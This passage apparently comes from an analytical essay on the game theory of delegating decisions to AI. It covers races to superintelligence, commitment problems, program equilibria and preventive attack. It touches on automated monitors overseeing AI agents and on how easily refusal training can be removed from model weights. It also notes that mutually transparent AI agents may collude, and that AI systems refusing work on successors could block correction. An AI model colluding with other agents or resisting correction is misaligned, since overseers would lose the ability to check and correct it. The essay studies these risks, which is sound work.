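Governments face the same kind of pressure, because one that relies on people for defense or economic planning may fall behind one that relies on AI. Rulers may also like AI officials because a system they control will not take bribes, build up a power base or refuse an order on principle.

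Kulveit and colleagues predict that those who resist these pressures will eventually lose their place to those who don't. This can happen even if nobody lies and most firms never delegate their decisions. Suppose a firm with 1 percent of a market delegates its decisions to AI and its sales then grow by half each year, while its rivals keep making their own decisions and their sales stay level. After 12 years, the firm will have more than half the market.

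The argument depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios like this one, observes that they assume, explicitly or implicitly, uninterrupted technological progress. Where people still make better decisions than AI, competition discourages delegation, because a firm that delegates too much will lose business to more careful rivals.

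### Evidence from an AI company

Some of the most detailed figures on delegation in 2026 come from AI research. In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its model Claude performs. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26 percent of this work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of the task under close human direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

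Anthropic has also delegated much of the supervision. About 30,000 AI agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that people see about 50 of them.

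These figures are Anthropic's own, about its own product. The company built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to have independent evaluators monitor figures like these.

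The index also measures who does the work, not who chooses its goals. A laboratory could let a model run most of its experiments and still choose every goal itself. One AI company's research also doesn't show how much an ordinary firm or a ministry delegates.

The figures suggest that laboratories will next face pressure to cut human review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code. A rival willing to do without human reviewers could move faster. Anthropic argued that one laboratory pausing alone would only change who was in the lead.

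### Keeping control or delegating

A simple game shows why rivals might delegate even if they would all rather keep control. Companies A and B each make one choice. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

| | B keeps control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps control | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B keeps control of its decisions, company A gets a payoff of 4 by delegating its own to AI and 3 by keeping control. If B delegates, A gets 1 by delegating and 0 by keeping control. A therefore does better by delegating in either case, and so does B. Both delegate and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept control. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies would prefer a deal to keep control, but the deal is not self-enforcing, because each could get 4 instead of 3 by breaking it while the other complied.

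Knowing all the payoffs doesn't change the outcome here, because the companies already know them. If A's truthful AI reports that A intends to keep control, B's best response is still to delegate. A's leaders can see this, so they will probably intend to delegate too, and their AI will report that.

Now suppose that a company that delegates alone gets 2 instead of 4, and nothing else changes. Each company then prefers to keep control if the other does, since 3 is more than 2, but still prefers to delegate if the other does, since 1 is more than 0. This is an assurance problem, in which each company will keep control if it is confident enough that the other will too.

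If A thinks B will keep control with probability q, then keeping control is worth 3q to A, and delegating is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. A should therefore keep control if q is greater than one half.

A statement of intent from B could give A that confidence, but only if A has a reason to believe it. Even if B plans to delegate, it wants A to keep control, because B then gets 2 instead of 1. B would therefore promise restraint whether or not it meant it, so A learns nothing from an ordinary promise. A truthful AI that knew B's plans could make the promise believable. Once both companies believed each other's promises, neither would gain by switching to delegation, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each would.

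### What the truth about delegation could change

Companies may be in a prisoner's dilemma only because they think delegating decisions to AI is safe for the company that does it. A truthful AI might report that it isn't, for example because a company that hands over its main decisions is likely to lose control of systems it can no longer do without. The effect of such a report depends on who would be harmed.

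Suppose the expected harm is 2, and subtract it from the payoffs in the original game.

| Harm from delegating | Both keep control | Lone delegator | Its rival | Both delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Each delegator loses 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Everyone loses 2 if anyone delegates | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

If each side that delegates decisions to AI harms only itself, keeping control is the better choice whatever the rival does. A believable report would then solve the problem without a promise from anyone.

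If a single company's decision to delegate endangers everyone, the report creates an assurance problem instead. A company that expects its rival to keep control will keep control too. But if it expects its rival to delegate, it does better to delegate as well, because holding back wouldn't prevent the harm and would give it −2 instead of −1.

In that case, learning about the danger separately is not enough. If A doesn't know whether B has heard or believed the report, A may expect B to delegate and so delegate too. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find something similar for two countries that can either develop AI at a baseline pace or speed up by neglecting safety. Both tend to speed up when the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risk. If the risk is larger, they may still speed up, but cooperation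 becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues want countries to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. They assume that both countries already perceive the same risks, but in practice a trusted report would have to create that shared perception.

A truthful AI could also miss the danger. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people can lose influence even while each AI system does exactly what its user asked. If a manager asks whether it is safe to let AI choose the company's suppliers, the honest answer may be yes, and it may also be yes for hiring and investment. Kulveit and colleagues fear the combined effect of such decisions across many organizations. They suggest tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, but acknowledge that human influence is hard to measure.

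The truth can leave both companies worse off. If both hold back because they overestimate the danger, an honest report that delegation is safe returns them to the original game. Both then delegate, and each one's payoff falls from 3 to 1.

### Whether the race to superintelligence is a problem of trust

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states racing to build superintelligence face an assurance problem, which they call a trust dilemma. They assume, as people who justify racing often do, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They don't defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should expect a race to be disastrous.

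A rival that saw such an advantage coming might go to war to prevent it. Gaining the advantage would also require extremely fast progress, which would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Even if the state kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power over their own country. A democracy that raced to protect itself from a foreign dictatorship could therefore become a dictatorship itself.

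In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. These are the payoffs of the assurance game above with 10 in place of 3, so a state needs much less confidence in its rival to hold back. It should do so if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine, or about 11 percent. They conclude that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still work.

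They also give an example in which a state races despite the danger. The United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. If a trusted source convinced it that the chance of China building superintelligence was only 5 percent, holding back would be safer.

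The 11 percent figure depends on the assumption that holding back alone is only slightly worse than a mutual race. This is hard to reconcile with Katzke and Futerman's premise that states regard being at a rival's mercy as a worst-case outcome. If holding back alone were worth −7 instead of 0, a state would need to be at least 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back too. If its leaders were sure they could control superintelligence, they might expect more than 10 from having it alone, and would then want to race even if they trusted their rival completely.

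The argument also applies to only part of the race to delegate. Katzke and Futerman think states could detect a superintelligence project because it would need enormous data centers, but they are pessimistic about arms control for AI in general because civilian and military uses look alike and both will be widespread. Most delegation involves these more general uses, and satellites can't show whether a ministry has stopped checking its AI system's recommendations.

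### Racing despite a known danger

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a known catastrophe may not deter states from racing. In his model, two players compete to deploy a powerful AI system worth V, at a cost of I. The system is safe with probability π. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D, no matter who deployed it. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

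leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

A player faces the same expected loss from a disaster whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect the choice. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose V is 25, I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 100. The leader gets 20 − 20 − 10 = −10 and the follower gets −20, so a developer can expect to lose by deploying the system, but to lose more if its rival deploys it. If D rises to 200, the payoffs fall to −30 and −40, and leading is still better by 10.

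Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which players deploy at an expected loss. In this example, the region runs from 12.5 to 37.5 when D is 100 and from 12.5 to 62.5 when D is 200, so learning that the disaster would be worse does not make a player any more willing to follow. For the same reason, Tan expects a limited AI disaster to have little effect unless it leads governments to change the payoffs.

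However, if neither player deploys, both get 0, which is better than −10. A player that was sure its rival would wait would therefore wait too. Tan sets this possibility aside because he assumes that the race has already started and that the rival will speed up by default. Within the suicide region, his players also have an assurance problem, and they race because they do not trust each other. A larger D helps in one respect, because it widens the range of values in which two players who trust each other would both wait. Tan's disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is largely about whether rivals can regain that trust once they have started racing.

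As AI improves, trust could also stop being enough to make both players wait. In the example with D at 100, once V rises above 37.5, a player does better by deploying the system even if the rival is certain to wait, which puts the players back in a prisoner's dilemma.

Tan adds that players race harder when each believes its own system is the safer one. Suppose each thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Each now expects −30 from following and −10 from leading, so the advantage of leading doubles from 10 to 20. Either player would race to deploy a system worth almost nothing to keep the other from going first. Tan notes that the heads of several AI companies have justified their efforts this way.

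Learning the truth could make a large difference here. The two beliefs cannot both be right, and a trusted comparison might show that A's system is safe with probability 0.8 and B's with probability 0.7. B would then get −22.5 by deploying first and −20 if A deployed first, so B would never deploy. A would no longer need to deploy before B does, and it would also wait, since deploying would bring it −10. But the gap in safety has to be large enough. If B's system were safe with probability 0.75, B would again rather deploy first than let A do so.

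Tan expects that reliable monitoring would calm the early part of a race, because a leader that knows its rival is years behind can take its time over safety. Near the end, it could speed the race up, because a player that sees its rival about to deploy may rush to deploy first, even if its own system is unsafe.

He therefore recommends changing what the players stand to gain or lose. If the follower in the original example were sure to receive 40 percent of the prize, neither player would race to deploy until V reached 62.5, when the expected benefits would cover both players' expected losses. But a winner with a decisive advantage might refuse to share, so this remedy has a commitment problem of its own. Tan also suggests that players deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy a system without independent safety certification. This doesn't depend on the winner's goodwill, but the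 deposit would have to be twice D to deter players fully, and Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much.

### How delegation shifts power over time

In these games, companies choose once whether to delegate, but a company that delegates this year may be stronger next year. If AI speeds up the company's research, for example, the company will have better AI to delegate to. Delegation then resembles the territorial concessions in earlier examples, because each step changes what the parties can demand later.

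A lasting head start can turn an assurance problem back into a prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game, a company that delegates alone gets 2 in that round instead of 3. Suppose its head start then brings it an extra 0.2 in every later round, and it values each round's payoffs at 0.9 times those of the round before. The extra income is worth 1.8 today, more than the 1 it gave up. Any lasting gain above about 0.11 per round has the same effect, as long as the rival cannot catch up or retaliate.

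The race can therefore create the power shifts that make deals fail. If both sides delegate at the same pace, their relative strength may hardly change. But if one moves much faster, the other may expect to be far weaker soon and refuse any agreement that requires it to wait. Anthropic's figures show that a company's use of AI can change a great deal in six months, though they don't show how much faster its research became as a result.

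Delegation can also be hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in human skills for a task once they think AI will take it over, which may be well before AI does so. Suppose both companies have delegated and now get 1 per round, but would get 3 again if they took back control together. The gain of 2 per round is worth 20 to each of them today. If rebuilding its human workforce would cost each company more than 20, neither will take back control, even if they trust each other completely. A truthful warning about delegation would have been far more useful before they lost those skills.

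The people who want to reverse the process may also lose the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies and polices the streets with AI needs them much less, and the paper compares it to states that live on oil revenue. Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible. There is no direct historical test of this, because even the most repressive governments have depended on people to carry out their orders.

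### Many firms and one defector

Assurance becomes harder as the number of competitors grows. Suppose several firms face the assurance game, and a single defector leaves all the others with a payoff of 0. As before, each firm will keep control only if it thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that all the others will.

Suppose each firm is 95 percent sure that any given rival will keep control of its decisions rather than delegate them to AI, and the rivals decide independently. With five firms, each sees an 81 percent chance that the other four will all keep control, so it keeps control too. With 15 firms, that chance falls to 49 percent, so every firm delegates, even though its confidence in each rival hasn't changed.

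Truthful AI could help by raising that 95 percent closer to certainty, but every firm would have to take part. If one firm refused to answer, and the rest thought there was only a 40 percent chance that it would keep control, they would all delegate, even if they were certain that every other firm would keep it.

Adding players does not make the shared danger a stronger deterrent. Tan argues that the harm from a disaster still cancels out with any number of players. A firm that expects at least one of its 14 rivals to cause the disaster anyway has little reason to think its own restraint will prevent it.

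But a small firm that delegates may take only a little business from the others at first, so it may be too pessimistic to assume that one defector ruins everyone else at once. The firm in the earlier example started with 1 percent of the market and needed 12 years to win more than half of it, so its rivals would have had time to respond if they could see what it was doing.

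## How truthful AI can make promises more credible

If rivals can see what a firm is doing, they can respond when it breaks a promise, and the prospect of that response may be enough to make the firm keep the promise. Truthful AI could therefore ease commitment problems as well as reduce private information. How much it helps depends on what the parties can do with what they learn.

### Meaning a promise and keeping it

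Suppose company A promises not to delegate its main decisions to AI, and a truthful AI that has read all of A's files confirms that A's leaders mean it. Company B then learns what A's leaders intend today. But B also needs to know what A will do next year, when delegating may be far more profitable or A may have a new chief executive.

An honest forecast may only confirm that A will break its promise once it benefits from doing so. A report that A intends to keep its promise is enough when A would want to keep it as long as B kept its own, as in the assurance game. For other promises, something has to reduce what A gains by breaking them. Truthful AI can help by exposing a breach sooner, or by letting B check that a commitment device binds A.

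### How quickly a rival finds out

Suppose companies A and B play the original delegation game every month. Each gets 3 if both keep control and 1 if both delegate. If only one delegates, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company keeps control until it learns that the other has delegated, and then delegates permanently. If one company cheats by delegating first and its rival takes n months to find out, the cheater gets 4 a month for those n months and 1 a month afterward.

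Both companies value each month's payoff at δ times the previous month's. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4(1 − δ^n)/(1 − δ) + δ^n/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ^n ≥ 1/3.

With δ at 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 to each company. Cheating is worth about 29.5 if the rival finds out after 10 months and about 30.6 if it finds out after 11, so the agreement holds only if cheating is detected within 10 months. More patient companies can tolerate a longer delay.

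| δ per month | Longest delay at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 months |
| 0.90 | 10 months |
| 0.95 | 21 months |

If A and B learn about each other only from finished products and departing employees, detecting cheating might take a year. With δ at 0.9, neither could then trust the other to keep control. A truthful AI that could see each company's records and reported every month would cut the delay to one month, and cheating would be worth only 13. This would solve the commitment problem by making the agreement self-enforcing, even with the same monthly payoffs and no court to enforce it.

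The threat behind the agreement is believable, because once A has delegated, B does better by delegating too. But if B wrongly concluded that A had cheated, both would drop from 3 a month to 1 for good, a loss worth 20 to each. The reports therefore have to be accurate as well as fast, and cover the places where a cheater would hide the work.

The agreement fails if cheating brings a decisive advantage before the rival finds out, since retaliation then has no effect. A cheater certain to get 4 a month forever would have 40 instead of 30, and would do better by cheating however patient it was. Often, cheating would have only some chance of bringing such an advantage. If detection takes five months, unsuccessful cheating is worth about 22.3, so the agreement holds as long as the chance of success is below about 44 percent. If the advantage would bring 10 a month after those five months, the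 limit falls to about 15 percent. Faster reporting still helps, because it also gives the cheater less time to gain the advantage.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

When one party is well ahead, the other's main threat is to start racing again, and that threat weakens as the lead grows. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) describes a pact that preserves this threat. The laggard stops its own research, and in return the leader shares part of what it learns.

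In their model, two states can each pay for research in every period. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each new discovery by the leader has some chance of being transformative AI, which ends the race, gives the winner a lasting benefit and imposes a lasting cost on the loser. Under the pact, the leader gives the laggard one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard does any research, both permanently return to racing.

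The leader gains because it is sure to finish first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both also have fewer accidents, since only one is trying anything new.

Paying the laggard to stay out can be much less reliable. If it receives a single sum, it can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments can fail because the laggard falls further behind while it waits. Eventually it would be too far behind to race, and the leader would have no reason to keep paying. Foreseeing this, the laggard would rejoin the race shortly before that point. The leader would then stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, so the deal fails from the start. Stafford and Trager find that payments can work for some values in their model, but that sharing sometimes works where payments fail, especially when ordinary discoveries come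 quickly and transformative AI is still far off.

The size of the gap between the leader and the laggard matters too. In one of their examples, the leader has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each new discovery has a 10 percent chance of being transformative. With a gap of one discovery, the laggard would rather race. With a gap of three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing, because it no longer fears being overtaken. Only a gap of two works for both. When they reduced the cost of losing from 4 to 1 per period, no gap worked, because the leader had too little to fear from a race. A higher cost of losing can therefore make this kind of deal easier to reach.

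The pact can work despite some secrecy. If the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research, the laggard may still comply when the breakthrough is distant or when accidents are likely or severe. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one on a fixed schedule instead. In other cases, the laggard would gain by researching in secret, and the leader would expect this and refuse to share anything. A truthful AI in the laggard's laboratories could make a deal possible in those cases.

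Stafford and Trager compare the pact to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. It is hard to say how much of this restraint is due to the exchange. Some of the studies Stafford and Trager cite found that civilian help made countries more likely to seek weapons, although one of these also found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons program.

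Another problem with the AI version is that the model stops when the leader reaches transformative AI and treats how much the loser is harmed as fixed. A real laggard would want to know what the leader planned to do after that point, when the laggard would no longer have any threat to make.

### Programs that read each other

A party can also make a promise binding by handing the decision to a machine it cannot later overrule. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a version of this in 2004, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends it. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing an action. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

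In the delegation game, suppose each company submits a program that keeps control if the other program is an exact copy of itself and delegates otherwise. Each company then gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program delegates and A gets at most 1, so A has no reason to change. The companies therefore cooperate even though they play this prisoner's dilemma only once.

The exact-copy rule is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one program would be enough to end cooperation. To avoid this problem, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses programs that reason about each other's behavior and can cooperate without being identical. One such program cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. As Duclaux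 and colleagues recount, Critch and colleagues proved that two of these programs cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. A defector can't exploit such a program, because the program can't find a proof that a defector will cooperate.

Programs can also simulate each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes one that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 0.05, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations that ends when one program cooperates outright, after 20 programs on average. The rest of the chain copies that choice, so both players cooperate. A program that always delegates would get 4 one time in 20 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.15, compared with the 3 it could get by cooperating.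 With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, so each simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average and the process might never finish.

All of these designs need enforcement as well as truth. A's program can reassure B only if it is the program that will make A's decision. If A's board could overrule it after B's program had chosen to keep control, the board could raise A's payoff from 3 to 4. B therefore needs to know both what A's program is and that A can no longer replace it.

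Companies may also refuse to let a rival read their AI systems in full. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about each other, much as an outsider can question a model without seeing how it works inside. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could support and the amount that emerged as the more successful programs spread.

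AI agents that can read each other may find it easier to collude, which is a concern because developers sometimes rely on agents to check one another. If two companies opened their AI systems to each other to make a promise credible, those systems might also find it easier to collude.

### Showing secrets only to a rival that is bound

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) applies the same idea to private information. In its example of two countries, inspectors who came to measure an army's strength would also discover its weak point.

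For example, suppose country 1 offers country 2 a share of a territory worth 1, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting a war, whoever wins. Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A strong country 2 will therefore accept no less than 0.6, and a weak one no less than 0.2. Country 1 thinks there is a 20 percent chance that country 2 is strong. Offering 0.2 gives country 1 an average of 0.68, while offering 0.6 gives it 0.4, so it offers 0.2 and fights if country 2 turns out to be strong.

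A strong country 2 could prove its strength by inviting inspectors. But country 1 would then offer only 0.6, which is what country 2 expects from war, and could also launch a surprise attack on country 2's weak point. So country 2 keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side use a device that carries out an agreed plan and reveals that side's secrets only if the rival uses a matching device. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the rival. In the example, the plan could forbid an attack on the weak point and give country 2 a share of 0.7 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Without a war, a strong country 2 gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and country 1 gets 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it would expect from fighting a strong army. A weak country 2 does as well as before.

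They prove that such devices can support a very wide range of outcomes. An outcome must be feasible, and it must give each player, whatever its private information, at least what it could expect if the others punished it. The range includes the fully efficient trades that Myerson and Satterthwaite showed traders cannot achieve when they can misstate their values. Keeping secrets from a rival that deviates is an important part of the design, because some punishments would not work if the rival knew everything.

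The proof assumes that nobody can disclose something false and that the devices bind their users. A truthful AI might prevent false disclosures, but country 1's promise not to attack depends on its device being binding. If country 1 could switch off its device after learning where the weak point was, country 2 would be no safer than with ordinary inspectors. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current systems lack these abilities and present their result as an upper limit on what cooperation could achieve.

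### Agents that learn to commit

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* tested whether self-interested AI agents could learn to use a binding device. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees what the others have proposed, and accepts or rejects the joint plan. If all accept, the software carries out the plan; otherwise, each agent acts freely.

In a prisoner's dilemma, agents that could make commitments learned to propose cooperation and commit to it. When they had not all committed, their probability of cooperating fell to zero. Agents trained separately with an ordinary learning method, and with no way to commit, settled on mutual defection.

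In another game, no deal within a single round could benefit both agents. If one agent gave way, it lost 1 and the other gained 2, and if both made the same choice, they got nothing. When the agents could commit several rounds ahead, they learned to take turns giving way, and each earned an average of 0.5 per round. The researchers also tested groups of two, three, five and ten agents that could contribute to a shared fund. When training penalized proposals that left any agent worse off, the agents accepted the joint plan more than 99 percent of the time at every group size.

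So agents that care only about their own rewards can find good agreements when something else enforces them. The experiments can't show whether the agents would have kept promises they could break, because the software made breaking them impossible. The agents also knew each other's proposals before committing, so more honesty about those proposals could not have replaced the software. Two rival states would have to build the equivalent themselves and trust that neither could switch it off.

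### Promises that must survive a decisive advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* looks at a case where the United States may soon hold a decisive advantage through AI, so ordinary retaliation may be impossible. A restrained US government would gain nothing by using the advantage to threaten a rival's survival, while an aggressive one would gain a great deal. The rival has to decide whether to attack first without knowing which kind of government it faces.

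A government can try to tie its hands by arranging to suffer a penalty if it breaks its word. Public promises do this to some extent, because breaking them damages a government's reputation. The penalty makes a promise credible only if it is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain from using the advantage.

In the paper's model, a government can't show that it is restrained through sunk costs, such as giving up money now whatever happens later. Suppose the United States would lose 2 from an attack, and an aggressive government would gain 10 from a decisive advantage. A restrained government would pay up to 2 to avoid the attack. An aggressive one would pay up to 12, because avoiding the attack also lets it gain the 10. An aggressive government will therefore pay any sum that a restrained one would, so the rival can't learn from the payment which kind it faces. A truthful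 AI could reveal this if it knew the leaders' aims and the rival believed it.

Two obstacles would remain. First, the future gains from breaking a promise may outgrow any penalty the parties can arrange today. If AI makes the economy grow very quickly, a financial penalty that seems enormous now may later seem trivial. Other countries may no longer be able to punish a state with a decisive advantage, and American voters may not object if their leaders profit from breaking a promise to an adversary.

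The second obstacle is that intentions change. Leaders leave office, and those who stay may change their aims as they gain power. Suppose the rival would lose 2 units by attacking now and 20 if the United States later used its advantage. Even if the rival is certain that the present government is restrained, it will wait only if the chance of that changing is no more than 2/20, or 10 percent. A truthful AI can establish what the government wants now, but a single election might bring more than a 10 percent chance of different aims.

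According to the paper, the prospects are better when the rival doubts that the United States will gain such an advantage at all. A rival that puts the chance of that advantage at one in four can tolerate up to a 40 percent chance that American intentions will change. A trusted AI could then do harm by truthfully confirming that the advantage was coming. The limit would drop back to 10 percent, and a rival that had been willing to wait might attack.

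Some of the paper's more speculative proposals would create penalties that don't depend on reputation. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Or a penalty could follow automatically, somewhat like the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which allowed UN sanctions to return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A truthful AI could help establish whether a country had broken its promise, but it could not ensure that the chips were worth more than the advantage gained by breaking it, or stop the United States from taking them back by force.

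### Limits built into the AI

*Demonstrating Restraint* calls its strongest commitments foreclosure guarantees. These would make the feared action impossible or extremely difficult instead of merely discouraging it. Developers could build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or that refuse to use them even when their operators ask.

One way to try this is through a model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. The specification could prohibit the AI from helping to violate another country's sovereignty. If every American AI system reliably followed that rule, the US government could not use AI to overpower a rival, even if American leaders wanted to. The AI would then enforce the promise as well as report on it.

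Developers currently can't make a system follow its specification reliably, and owners can change the system later. According to the paper, anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. A rival would therefore need to know that the system had the rule, that nobody had later removed it, and that no secret system lacked it. A truthful AI might accurately describe its own rules, but its answer would be little evidence of what a retrained copy would do, and that copy might not be truthful.

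An AI system that refuses to attack a rival may still help build a successor that doesn't refuse. To prevent this, each generation would have to refuse to work on any successor that lacks the same limit. That would be very hard to achieve, and it could be dangerous, because developers may need to change an AI system's goals to correct a mistake. The limit might also have to cover ordinary scientific research, since a government could use the results to build weapons that work without AI.

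A rule that the owner can remove may still be useful if removing it takes time and other countries can see it happen. The paper suggests public procedures for changing a specification, and audits whenever someone removes a guarantee. This would bring the problem closer to the delegation game with delayed detection. The government would have a reason to keep the rule if its rival would learn of the change in time to respond.

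### Testing leaders for lies

With reliable lie detection, a rival could question leaders directly instead of relying on an AI system that has read their files, but it would face the same two obstacles.

Suppose the rival in the last example is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the president is secretly aggressive. The rival can tolerate only a 10 percent chance, so without a test it attacks. But suppose the president passes a lie detector test that gives the right result 90 percent of the time, whether or not the person is lying. The rival's estimate of the chance that he is aggressive then falls to about 4.5 percent, so it can wait.

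If there is also an 8 percent chance that a restrained president will change his mind or that an aggressive one will replace him, the total risk is about 12 percent, and the rival attacks despite the test. A perfect lie detector would lower the risk to 8 percent and prevent the attack. But if the chance of such a change were 12 percent, no lie detector could prevent it, because the president would be telling the truth about his present intentions.

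Regular tests could catch some changes of mind. *Demonstrating Restraint* similarly argues that continuing diplomacy can renew a rival's confidence that a government's aims have not changed. Each test would have to come early enough for the rival to act on the result, since a president who already had a decisive advantage could refuse the next one. The most informative test would be the last one before the president gained that advantage, but if the president failed it, the rival would have its strongest reason to attack.

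## Rival states and the risk of preventive attack

A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage through AI may attack before it finds out how the rival would use that advantage. Delaney considers this a serious danger in the period before any country develops superintelligence. The United States and China are the obvious pair to test the argument on.

### Why a country might attack first

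A rival's AI is harder to assess than its tanks, which satellites can count. A government can estimate a data center's capacity from satellite images and public information, but these don't show which algorithms are running inside or what the resulting AI can do. Delaney expects AI capabilities to become harder to judge as developers keep their best models internal for longer, although a spy in the rival's leading project would help. He thinks openness would probably make war less likely, but notes that a government that learned more about its rival's progress might become more worried.

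Delaney is more concerned about commitment. Countries keep treaties partly because they would lose trade and military cooperation by breaking them, and a country with a decisive advantage could ignore those losses. He adds that the rival's superintelligence would not be intolerable in itself. Most countries would much rather receive a guaranteed share of the new wealth than risk a nuclear war, but nobody can provide that guarantee.

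To estimate roughly when B would attack, suppose it would lose 100 if A gained a decisive advantage and used it against B. B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A's program will bring such an advantage, and a 50 percent chance that A would then use it against B. B's expected loss from waiting is therefore 25. If an attack has a 60 percent chance of ending the program, it reduces that expected loss by 15, so B attacks if it expects to lose less than 15 from the fighting and any retaliation.

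An attack that only delays A is worth less to B. If success halves the danger, the attack saves B 7.5. Destroying a data center might have this effect, since A would keep its researchers and what they had learned. A believable promise from A would also make an attack less worthwhile. If B thought the chance of abuse was 20 percent instead of 50, even an attack that could end the program would save it only 6.

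### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from a similar fear but treat the threat of attack as a way to keep the peace. They expect states to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. If every state expects to be sabotaged, none should make such a bid. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

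The threat of sabotage has to be strong enough to stop A from building. Suppose A's program costs 20 and is worth 60 to A if it succeeds, and A loses only the program if it is sabotaged. If sabotage works 60 percent of the time, A expects a net gain of 0.4 × 60 − 20 = 4, so it builds. B still gains from attacking if the attack costs it less than 15. A gives up only if sabotage works more than two thirds of the time. At lower success rates, the threat can lead to both the race and the attack it was supposed to prevent.

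Unlike a treaty, the threat of sabotage can deter A even if A doesn't trust B's promises. But B has to notice A's program in time and distinguish it from ordinary AI research, and a truthful AI could help with both. A also needs some assurance that B won't sabotage programs that stay within the accepted limits, or use the delay to get ahead itself. B can't bind itself to this restraint, so the commitment problem returns.

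### Would AI end nuclear deterrence?

Fearon doubts that the shift in power would be large enough to justify such fears. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or defend perfectly against nuclear attack. Both tasks are extremely complex, and nobody could test a plan under real conditions before relying on it. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect important systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

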